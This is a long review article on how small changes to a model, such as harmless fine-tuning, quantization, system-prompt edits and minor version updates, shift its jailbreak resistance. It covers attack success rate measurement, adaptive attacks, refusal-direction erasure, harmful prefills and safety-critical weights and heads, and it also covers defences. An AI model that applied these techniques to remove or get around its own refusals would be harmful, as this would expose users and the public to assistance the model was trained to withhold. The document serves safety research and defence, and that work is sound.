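# How Small Changes to a Model's Architecture or Training Can Sharply Alter Its Resistance to Jailbreaks

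## Jailbreak resistance, how it is measured, and what counts as a small change

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreak resistance is how rarely the model gives such help under a stated set of attacks, settings and judging rules. Researchers have reported that resistance can rise or fall sharply after changes that seem minor, such as a few hundred steps of further training on harmless text, compressing the model, or a new release whose version number differs by a decimal. The apparent size of the effect depends heavily on how testers measure resistance, and whether the effect is surprising depends on what "minor" means.

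### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a network of numbers, called weights, that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not reliably teach it to refuse harmful requests. They then train it further on examples of good replies and on scores that reward some replies over others. This second stage includes harmful requests, and the training rewards the model for refusing them.

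Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps "helpful-only" variants with less of this safety training to test raw capability. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's account of a model's tests), Anthropic reported that the helpful-only variants of four Claude models ran a simulated campaign of political manipulation on social media. The fully trained versions refused. A comparatively late part of training therefore adds refusal to a model that could otherwise do the task.

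A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. Each prompt produces its own activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. Researchers have found a direction in these activations, called the refusal direction, along which requests that the model refuses differ from requests that it answers.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack puts every harmful request into the same template, regardless of how the model replies. An adaptive attack changes the prompt after each refusal, usually by having a second language model reword it based on the target's reply, until the attack succeeds or runs out of attempts. Static attacks take little compute and are easy to repeat, but they become less effective over time because developers can train models against well-known templates.

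Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran both kinds of attack against two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. Six fixed templates, tried on every request for a total of 46,956 attempts per model, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An adaptive search, in which an attacker model grew a tree of candidate prompts and pruned the weak branches, succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. The gap in percentage points can be far wider on smaller models. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that fixed templates succeeded 12.2% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while an attacker model that had learned by trial and error succeeded 94% of the time.

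Static attacks can be strong. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a leading Chinese model with downloadable weights. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% under a single fixed attack. Testing whether a model refuses plainly worded requests therefore does not show whether it resists jailbreaks.

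### What an attack success rate depends on

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of attempts that a judge rules to have produced harmful help. A lower ASR means a more resistant model. Even the unit of counting varies, though. Many papers count requests instead of attempts, and score a request as a success if any one of up to *K* attempts on it succeeded. The two conventions can give very different pictures of one experiment. In a test of Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent, Anthropic found that 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but that 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third, fell at least once in 200 attempts. (That test concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads during a task, such as a web page. Testers score it in the same way as jailbreaks.)

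Measured resistance also depends on the choice of prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined the 160 "harmful" prompts used in one large comparison of jailbreaks and found questions such as how adult content creators manage their online presence. Answering that question breaks no sensible policy, but the comparison counted an answer as a successful jailbreak. Even with no attack, success rates on these prompts ranged from 31% to 52% across the models compared.

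The same attack on the same model can give very different attack success rates (ASRs), all of them defensible, depending on the attack's settings and budget. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran a well-known adaptive attack called PAIR against Mistral-7B, a small open model. With the most effective of three instruction templates for the attacker, ASR rose from 24% after one round of rewriting to 69% after three. Different templates succeeded on different requests, so an attacker who tried all three templates would have succeeded on 88% of requests.

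Sampling settings matter because a model normally picks each token partly at random. The temperature setting controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token, and at zero it gives nearly the same reply every time. When Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts from Llama 2 chat models, the success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 climbed steadily as the temperature rose. This happened because higher temperatures gave more prompts a slight chance of success per reply instead of practically none, which made at least one success likely over 49 draws.

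To decide whether a reply gives harmful help, studies of this size usually use a judge model, which evaluates the request and reply together, though some only search the reply for stock refusal phrases. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used both methods to score attacks that translate the request into a less common language. The phrase search gave an average ASR of 96.0%, while a judge model that also assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. The scores differed because many replies merely translated the request back into English, including 31 of the 50 the researchers read by hand from one target model. Agreeing on one judge model does not settle how to score replies, since *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that evaluation methods built on the same underlying model still differed substantially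 in how well they matched human labels.

The last kind of small change is to the system prompt, the text placed before a conversation that sets the model's role and instructions. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attack prompts fixed and changed only this text, using descriptions of ordinary personality traits unrelated to safety. ASR rose from 2% to 58% for one attack on Llama-2-7B and fell from 54% to as little as 2% for another on Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that researchers should treat ASR as a function of the model, the attack and the state that the context has put the model in, not as a fixed property of the model.

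Testers can instead measure what a successful attack costs. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, did this for four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A price is easier to interpret than a percentage at an arbitrary budget, but it still depends on the choice of requests and on the judge. With any measure, a difference between two versions of a model can be attributed to the models only if everything else on this list stays the same and a statistical test rules out chance.

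### What can change, and what "small" can mean

Most of the changes covered here act on the model's weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, to change its behaviour or adapt it to a task. It is benign when the data contain nothing harmful and nobody intends it to affect safety. A popular form that takes less compute is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices that adjust their effect. Quantization rounds weights or intermediate values so they can be stored with fewer bits, which makes the model small enough to run on modest hardware. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit weight.

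Architecture can also matter. In a mixture of experts (MoE), a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so only part of the model processes each token. A change to such a model may alter the experts or which of them process a request.

People call a change small in at least four senses. It may involve few training steps. It may move the model only a short distance in weight space, where each model is a point whose coordinates are its weights. It may barely change scores on capability tests. Or the developer may have given the new model a minor version number.

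A small amount of ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune two small open models in 4-bit form on 14,624 harmless instructions and answers, in batches of 64. One pass through such a dataset takes about 229 updates to the weights, a tiny fraction of the original training. In every case, the tuned models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than the originals. The requests were plainly worded, without jailbreaks, so the result is more direct evidence about refusal in general than about resistance to attack.

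A change that is small in one of the four senses is often large in another. Quantization can alter nearly every weight without any training steps. A new system prompt doesn't change the weights, yet Park and colleagues still saw a swing of 56 percentage points. Distance in weight space also leaves out direction. An aligned model sits in what researchers call a safety basin, a region in which random changes to the weights leave refusals intact. But a fine-tuning step is not random, and a short step in the wrong direction may do more harm than a long one elsewhere.

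Version numbers are the least informative guide to the size of a change. Anthropic's move from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 looks minor by number, but the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the new model as clearly the most capable one open to the public at its release. Franco tested both models with the same requests and the same panel of five judge models, and ASR rose from 2.72% to 8.19%. Fable 5 had been vulnerable almost only to adaptive search, but Fable 5.1 was also vulnerable to a single persuasive rewording, whose success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. Resistance improved against adaptive search on child-safety requests, where the success rate fell from 10.17% to 5.49%.

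The threefold rise should be discounted somewhat. Franco used a different attacker model in the second round, so he defends the direction of the change but not its exact size. Fable 5 also declined to reply more often, answering 56% of the adversarial prompts compared with 76% for Fable 5.1. Among prompts that drew an answer, the two models are much closer under adaptive search (9.7% and 12.1%). They remain far apart under persuasion (0.7% and 9.5%), and that gap is hard to discount.

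A disproportionate shift is a large change in ASR that accompanies a small change on one of these measures. The measure must be stated because a model can qualify on one and not another. Fable 5.1 qualifies if the measure is the version number, but probably not if it is capability. The personality prompts qualify by distance in weight space, and Fraser and colleagues' models qualify by training steps if their fulfilment rate is accepted as a substitute for ASR. No threshold for "large" is generally accepted, so a report of a shift should give the ASR before and after the change, because a rise from 1% to 5% is both an increase of four percentage points and a fivefold increase.

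### Why a few points matter

Attackers can attempt the same request many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. The table shows this chance for two models, with per-attempt ASRs of 1% and 5%.

| ASR per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
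|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

The two models would look almost equally safe on a chart of single attempts, but someone who made ten attempts would notice the difference.

Real attempts are correlated, so the formula usually overstates how much repeated attempts raise the success rate. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, a success rate of 0.56% over 200 independent attempts would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios; the actual number was 13.

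Much of the gap arises because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose the average success rate is 1% because one request in a hundred always succeeds and the other ninety-nine never do. The rate will then stay at 1% after ten attempts or a thousand. Attempts may also duplicate one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a run of a hundred draws per request at temperature zero, with one fixed prompt and a fixed random seed, so almost nothing could vary between draws. An adaptive attacker can in principle succeed more often than the formula gives, since it learns from each refusal. But in Franco's tree searches, about half of the successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, and later steps added fewer and fewer.

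Sampling a model repeatedly still makes a harmful reply more likely. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older and small model, without any jailbreak. Their stricter judge found no harmful replies when the model answered each request once. When the model answered each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature, the judge found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%. The judge's figure may be too high, because it had a hundred chances per request to mislabel a harmless reply as harmful.

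A shift of a few percentage points in jailbreak resistance can matter in practice, but much of a reported fifty-point shift can come from how resistance was measured. Do small changes to a model really alter its resistance this much, and can a developer detect the change before release?

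## Why refusal can change sharply when the weights change little

Refusal depends on a small part of what a language model computes, so a change that leaves most of the model unchanged can still disrupt it. Researchers have traced refusal to the opening words of a reply, a few directions in the activations, a small share of the weights, and a few attention heads (the units through which a model draws on earlier tokens). The earliest of these findings date from 2024 and concern open models that are now old. Later work has mostly confirmed that refusal is concentrated, but researchers disagree about where it is concentrated and how much any one location explains.

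### The first few tokens of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins, which they called shallow alignment. On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. To test how much the opening matters, they made the base version, which has had no safety training, continue from the first words of a refusal. With no opening supplied, the base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 16.4% when the reply had to start with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer opening cut the rate for Google's Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. Because a base model already continues a refusal once it has begun, safety training can make a model score well on safety tests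 by teaching it only the opening.

They then compared the safety-trained and base models token by token on harmful replies, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The models' predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. As the researchers supplied more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer, ASR rose from near zero to over 50%.

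Training helps to explain this. People rarely write example replies that start to help with something harmful and then stop. When developers later score the model's own replies, the model nearly always refuses from the first word, so training hardly ever penalises a harmful continuation.

Fine-tuning also affects these first tokens most. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients, which set the size and direction of each update, were largest at these tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Because the data were harmful, the experiment shows how fast refusal can disappear but little about what harmless data would do.

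*ShallowDefend*, a paper from October 2026, still treats shallow alignment as an established property of current models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) revised that account. It interrupted harmful replies with the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, then examined the model's activations at those tokens. The deeper into the reply the tokens were inserted, the more clearly the activations separated harmful from harmless content. So the model still carries information about harm while it writes a harmful answer, and only the link between that information and its behaviour is shallow.

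*ShallowDefend* (2026) tried to move that link by training a model to assess a conversation before committing to a decision. The effect of training spread over the whole assessment and peaked near the decision token. Overwriting the decision could still make the reply safer or less safe, although training had also made the text after it more robust. Some of the concentration had therefore moved later in the reply.

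### The refusal direction

At each layer of a model, the activations for a token form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in that space. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations:

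*r* = (mean over harmful instructions) − (mean over harmless instructions)

Each layer and token position gave a candidate for *r*, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate prompts.

Erasing the refusal direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous". Both interventions changed how often the models refused, so the direction is a cause of refusal and not just a correlate.

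Building the same erasure into the weights had little effect on the models' other abilities, but its effect on refusal varied between model families. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, ASR in three Qwen models rose from under 10% to between 78% and 84%. In three Llama-2 models, it rose to only between 4% and 23% with the default system prompt, and to between 61% and 80% without it. The Llama-2 prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and the Qwen prompt is minimal, but Arditi and colleagues found that the wording alone probably did not explain the gap. In Llama-2, at least, the context could support refusal by some route that erasing one direction did not block.

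Several later papers found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two of these papers. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones containing many directions, each of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. They showed that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, which fits the evidence from the middle of replies.

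*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, and those for safety and content policy were closer to one another than to those for underspecified requests or requests beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the refusals share, plus features particular to each kind that shape its style. Researchers still use a single direction as a working tool, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts one at each layer of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The shared core matters more than the number of directions for the effect of small changes, because a modest shift along it can affect many kinds of refusal at once.

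### A small share of the weights and heads

Activations come from weights, so some weights must matter more to refusal than others. In a 2024 pruning study, Wei and colleagues ranked weights using scores designed to decide which ones a developer can delete, and traced refusal to about 3% of them. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared one of those scores, SNIP, with their own. Their score multiplies how steeply the model's expected safety changes with a weight by how much such weights typically vary. They added random noise to the top-ranked weights and measured ASR on HarmBench. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had an ASR of 15.3% before any noise.

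| Share of weights disturbed | Chosen at random | Chosen by SNIP | Chosen by the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.3% | 28.2% | 42.4% |
| 1% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| 3% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 61.3% |
| 5% | 16.5% | 47.8% | 62.0% |

The older finding holds up, and the newer score suggests that the concentration is tighter than 3%. Disturbing one weight in a thousand produced well over half of the rise that disturbing 5% did. The 70-billion-weight version behaved similarly, going from 16.2% to 56.3% when noise hit the top 1%. (In mixture-of-experts models the sensitive weights lie in different places.)

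However, refusal is not necessarily stored only in the weights most sensitive to disturbance. Qi, Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B in its base form, which already complied with 55.1% of the requests. Adding noise to the top-ranked 1% of its weights raised that to 78.5%, so a model can have "safety-critical" weights before a developer has trained it to refuse. The ranking still shows where a disturbance does the most damage, which is what matters for small changes.

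The ranking also helped protect models. Training only the top 1% of weights on safe data for 100 steps cut the ASR of unaligned models by over 50%. Freezing the critical weights during 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction tuning kept the loss of safety within 1%.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, scored each attention head by how strongly its output pointed along the refusal direction. They then silenced the highest-scoring heads and counted harmful replies to 50 requests. Silencing a moderate number of heads substantially raised the share of harmful replies in all four models. In one example, Llama-3-8B refused a request, then answered it after they silenced 50 of its 1,024 heads. Many of the same heads scored highly across requests, and four in Llama-2 ranked near the top for every request. Successful jailbreak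 prompts also reduced the combined contribution of the eight most important heads, so they seem to weaken the same parts of the model that the experiment silenced.

Silencing many attention heads also damages a model in other ways, which makes the result harder to interpret. With 200 heads silenced, 46% of one Qwen model's replies were apologies for not understanding the question. Studies also disagree about where the critical heads are. Huang and colleagues found them mainly in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues (2025), using another method, found them mainly in the early layers. Early heads might detect harm and later heads might turn that into a refusal, but neither result establishes this.

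### The safety basin

These experiments disturb parts of the model that researchers chose for their importance. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, instead moved all the weights at once and asked how far they could go before refusal failed. They plotted

*f*(α) = *S*(θ + α*d*)

where θ stands for the aligned model's weights, *d* is a direction in weight space, α sets how far to move along it and *S* is the ASR of the resulting model. They drew *d* at random and scaled it, layer by layer, to the size of the model's own weights. A value of α = 0.1 therefore means a random change one-tenth as large as the weights themselves.

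In four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, ASR stayed low and flat around α = 0, then rose almost like a step. The flat region, named the safety basin, also appeared with a different set of requests and with a judge model in place of a search for refusal phrases. It was wider in Llama-2-13B than in Llama-2-7B. At α = −0.25, Llama-2-7B could still write and solve an arithmetic problem, but it complied with a request that the original had refused. At α = ±0.5 it produced gibberish, which a search for refusal phrases counts as compliance, so the far ends of the curves are weak evidence of harmful help.

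To compare models by a single number, Peng and colleagues defined the VISAGE score, the average safety margin over random moves:

VISAGE = E[*S*max − *S*(α)], with α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5

*S*max is the worst possible ASR, 100%, and the average leaves out any point that reaches it. A higher score means a safer neighbourhood. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.32, which corresponds to an average ASR of about 15% at the points counted. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored lower, at 73.26 in one of the paper's tables and 77.37 in another. On the unmodified models, ASR was 0.2% for Llama-2 and 2.5% for Vicuna, so ordinary testing showed little of this difference. The score also depends on the system prompt. Removing the default prompt from Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 cut its score from 74.11 to 20.78.

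The researchers proposed VISAGE as a way to predict how well refusal would survive fine-tuning, but their evidence for that is thin. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, ASR was 85.2% for Llama-2 and 89.2% for Vicuna, and after 100 examples it was 95.4% and 96.7%. VISAGE predicts this order, but the researchers compared only two models, and both had lost nearly all their resistance. The composition of the data had a clearer effect. When the researchers mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, ASR stayed at 0.2% for Llama-2 and 1.3% for Vicuna, and Llama-2's weights stayed inside its basin.

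Jailbreak prompts behaved differently from plain requests. Prompts that attackers had optimised against a particular model often stopped working after a slight random change to its weights. The Llama-2 result rests on six prompts, four of which worked on the original model. These findings suggest that such prompts are tuned to a model's exact weights, and that replaying old prompts against a changed model can make that model look more resistant than it is.

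### Random steps and the worst step

Refusal can survive a random change a tenth as large as the weights, yet six updates can destroy it. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) addressed this by comparing random changes with equally large changes in the most damaging direction they could find. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models kept their scores under random changes within a basin around the original weights, but every measured ability collapsed at the smallest plotted step in the most damaging direction.

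Peng and colleagues had thought the basin was peculiar to safety, because capability scores in their tests changed gradually. Chen and colleagues also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and they attribute the disagreement to scoring. A measure based on the probability of the right answer changes smoothly, while one that marks each answer right or wrong stays nearly constant within the basin and changes sharply at its edge. In the Mistral model they tested, the basin for safety was much smaller than the one for basic abilities, but in Llama and Qwen the two were about the same size, so refusal is not always the most fragile thing a model has learned.

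Both results can hold because the model has so many dimensions. A random step in a model with 7 billion weights is spread over 7 billion independent directions. In *n* dimensions, a random step of length *L* typically moves the model only about *L*/√*n* along any one direction chosen in advance. Chen and colleagues put the radius of the basin for Qwen2.5-7B at about 251, in the same units as the weights. The square root of 7 billion is roughly 84,000, so a random step to the edge of the basin typically moves the model only about 251/84,000, or 0.003, along the direction that would hurt it most.

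The distances that real training covers are much shorter than 251, as their measurements for the same model show.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Random noise at the edge of the basin | 251 |
| Official version for long documents | 152 |
| Going back to the base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca (harmless instructions), higher learning rate | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
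| Fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.071 |

Fine-tuning on harmful data moved the model less than a three-thousandth of the basin's radius. But if even a twentieth of that movement lies along the most damaging direction, it takes the model further in that direction than the random step of 251 does. The table has no safety scores at these distances, so we can't tell from it exactly where refusal fails. But moving the model further along the path of the harmful run made safety collapse quickly while its other abilities stayed intact.

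The third row shows that all the training that turned the base model into a chat model, including whatever taught it to refuse, moved the weights by only 26. The base model therefore lies well inside the basin, the radius within which random changes do no harm, so the basin gives no assurance about deliberate changes.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls between the two extremes. Along the path towards the long-document version, safety held up about as well as it did along random directions, but along the path of the Alpaca run the safe region was narrower and its edge sharper. Chen and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning which stays inside the basin should preserve earlier abilities is too optimistic as a general rule for refusal. Fraser and colleagues found that two small models fulfilled more unsafe requests after a short run on harmless instructions.

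A theorem limits how much the average score of a model's noisy copies can fall when the weights move in any direction, including the worst. The limit is the distance moved divided by √(2π)σ, where σ is the amount of random noise the model tolerates. With σ = 0.003, the limit reaches 100% at a distance of 0.0075, where it guarantees nothing. A stronger version extends the guarantee to a distance of about 0.01. Even the shortest fine-tuning run in the table moved the weights seven times that far.

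### Equal shifts with unequal effects

The steep edge of the basin is also partly a result of how testers count replies, because a model's tendency to comply can drift for some time before its replies change. A convenient scale for that tendency is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of complying. Zero means an even chance, and negative values mean that refusal is more likely.

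If a change to the weights raises the log-odds of complying with some request from −4 to −2, the chance of compliance rises from 1.8% to 12%. A second change of the same size raises the log-odds from −2 to 0 and the chance of compliance to 50%. The log-odds rise by 2 each time, but the first change adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 38. A third would bring the chance of compliance to 88%, so any further changes could add at most 12 points.

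The same arithmetic shows why testing only plain requests can miss a change that matters under jailbreaks. Suppose a plain request starts at −6 and a jailbreak adds 4, putting the jailbroken request at −2. If fine-tuning then adds 2 to both, compliance with the plain request rises from 0.2% to 1.8%, which a test of a few hundred prompts could easily miss. Compliance with the jailbroken request rises from 12% to 50%. Real shifts need not add up so neatly, but a model under attack is closer to the steep part of the curve.

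The harmful fine-tuning run that Qi, Panda and colleagues tracked roughly follows this pattern. ASR rose by 21 points over the first two updates and by 54 over the next two, but the corresponding increases in log-odds were 2.9 and 2.4, so the underlying change was, if anything, slowing down. The conversion to log-odds is only a rough guide, because ASR averages over many requests that start at different distances from the threshold.

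Small shifts in token probabilities matter more when alignment is shallow, meaning that the first few tokens largely determine whether the rest of the reply helps. A small shift in the probabilities of those tokens can then turn a complete refusal into a complete answer. At temperature zero the switch is abrupt, because the reply changes only when a different token becomes the most likely.

Thresholds do not explain the whole basin, because refusal within it can survive changes to the words that express it. Chen and colleagues added noise to nine copies of Qwen2.5-7B and asked each, at temperature zero, for help hacking a government database. All nine refused, but their wording varied, so the noise was large enough to change which tokens ranked highest.

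### Training that spreads refusal or flattens the landscape

If refusal is fragile because it is concentrated, spreading it out should make it sturdier. Qi, Panda and colleagues tried to spread it across more of the reply by training models on examples that begin with harmful text and then turn back to a refusal. This often made the models more robust to common exploits. Penalising large changes to the models' predictions for the first few tokens during later fine-tuning also limited the damage from harmful data.

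Huang and colleagues tried to spread refusal over more attention heads. While training a model to refuse 256 harmful instructions, they switched off a random half of the heads at each step so that refusal could not depend on a small group of them. They also mixed in harmless examples, for which they left every head on. After this training, the harm rate rose much more gradually as they switched off the most important heads, which is direct evidence that refusal had spread.

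The training made the models much more resistant to jailbreaks. Across four models and four attacks, the original models gave harmful replies at rates between 38% and 100%. After the training, 14 of the 16 rates were 4% or lower, and the other two, 21% and 8%, both came from Qwen-2. General abilities barely changed, and the models refused harmless requests about as often as before.

The spreading probably doesn't account for all of that improvement. The original models used for comparison had not received the extra safety training, which would probably have helped somewhat even with every head switched on. The tests also cover only attacks and silenced heads, so they don't show whether a model with more widely spread refusal would keep it through later fine-tuning or compression.

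Flattening the landscape is the other approach. Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights throughout the pre-training of a small GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. This widened its basin and reduced what it forgot in later fine-tuning, but the model had no refusals to lose. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tested refusal itself, using zeroth-order optimization. Ordinary training calculates the gradient of the loss, *f*, at the current weights. The zeroth-order method estimates it by trying the model at two nearby points:

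*g* = [*f*(θ + β*v*) − *f*(θ − β*v*)] / 2β × *v*

Here *v* is a random direction and β a small distance. Each update depends on how the model performs after a small change to its weights, so the method favours weights that are safe and stay safe when changed slightly.

The researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by a short zeroth-order stage on the layers that had proved most sensitive. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench while applying several disturbances to the model.

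| Disturbance | Original model | After ordinary safety training | After the zeroth-order stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Noise in the weights | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Noise in the activations | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Sensitivity is the difference between a disturbed row and the first row. For 4-bit weights and activations, it was 15 percentage points in the original model, 8 after ordinary safety training and about 5 after the zeroth-order stage, so most of the improvement came from ordinary safety training. Sensitivity to noise in the activations hardly fell at any stage. Using 4-bit weights and activations is also not a small disturbance, since it cut the original model's average score on 11 capability tasks from 68% to 56%.

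This experiment has the control that the work on attention heads lacks. Liu and colleagues compared ten zeroth-order steps with ten additional ordinary steps, and the zeroth-order steps gave a lower average ASR under every kind of disturbance. They took about 13% more training time, however, and the gains are often only a point or two and depend on choosing the right layers. When the researchers applied the method without selecting layers, ASR under the strongest weight noise did not change, even though the method trains against weight noise.

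## What experiments with fine-tuning have found

In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless, general-purpose data can weaken a model's refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and both models gave more harmful replies on average afterward. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 confirm that this can happen, but in some of them harmless data changed almost nothing, and in others the models refused more after training.

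### How repeatable the effect is

Fraser and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Dolly and on an equal-sized sample of Alpaca. They ran each combination with five random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, or passes through the data. With a control experiment, this produced 150 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that covers 44 kinds of harm, and used a judge model to count how many the checkpoint fulfilled.

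Compliance rose in all four combinations of model and dataset. The paper plots the original models' scores but does not give the numbers. For comparison, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured 26.7% on the same benchmark for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family. After four epochs on Dolly, Fraser and colleagues' Llama model fulfilled 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. They sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7, so the gap reflects chance in both training and sampling, and a team that trained the model only once could have reported either figure.

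The control experiment tested whether fine-tuning itself makes a model less safe, regardless of the data. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from both datasets but had the Llama model write the answers, then trained it on them. Its scores stayed far below those of the models trained on human-written answers. With the Dolly questions, the model became slightly safer than the original after one epoch and slightly less safe after several. Most of the effect therefore came from the human-written answers, not from LoRA or 4-bit weights.

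The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but the checkpoints it links to are the versions that Meta and Mistral AI released without instruction tuning. Such models have had little training in refusal and often continue a prompt instead of answering it, so part of the rise in compliance could come from the models learning to answer questions at all. The control fits that explanation too, because a model learns little about answering from its own poor answers. However, this experiment isn't the only evidence for the direction of the effect. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found that compliance also rose in the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model.

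A reply judged to fulfill a harmful request may not itself be harmful. Fraser and colleagues scored the replies to requests for hate speech with a tool that estimates how toxic a reader would find a text. In the Mistral model trained on Dolly, the average and maximum toxicity of the replies that fulfilled requests both rose. In the Llama model, the average barely changed, although the model fulfilled more requests. In one case, the Llama model answered a request for political insults with a mild remark about the economy, and the judge counted the request as fulfilled.

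### The task and language of the data

A model's resistance to harmful requests after fine-tuning can depend heavily on the task it learns. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B separately on each of three harmless tasks, then tested it on plainly worded harmful requests from three benchmarks. On average, the model gave harmful replies to 6.2% of requests after learning to classify the sentiment of film reviews, 46.4% after learning to write code and 66.0% after learning to solve school maths problems.

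The amount of data does not explain this ranking, since the maths and sentiment sets each had 5,000 examples and the code set had 10,000. The form of the answers may explain some of it, because fine-tuning on one-word labels gives a model little training in writing the long answers that harmful help requires.

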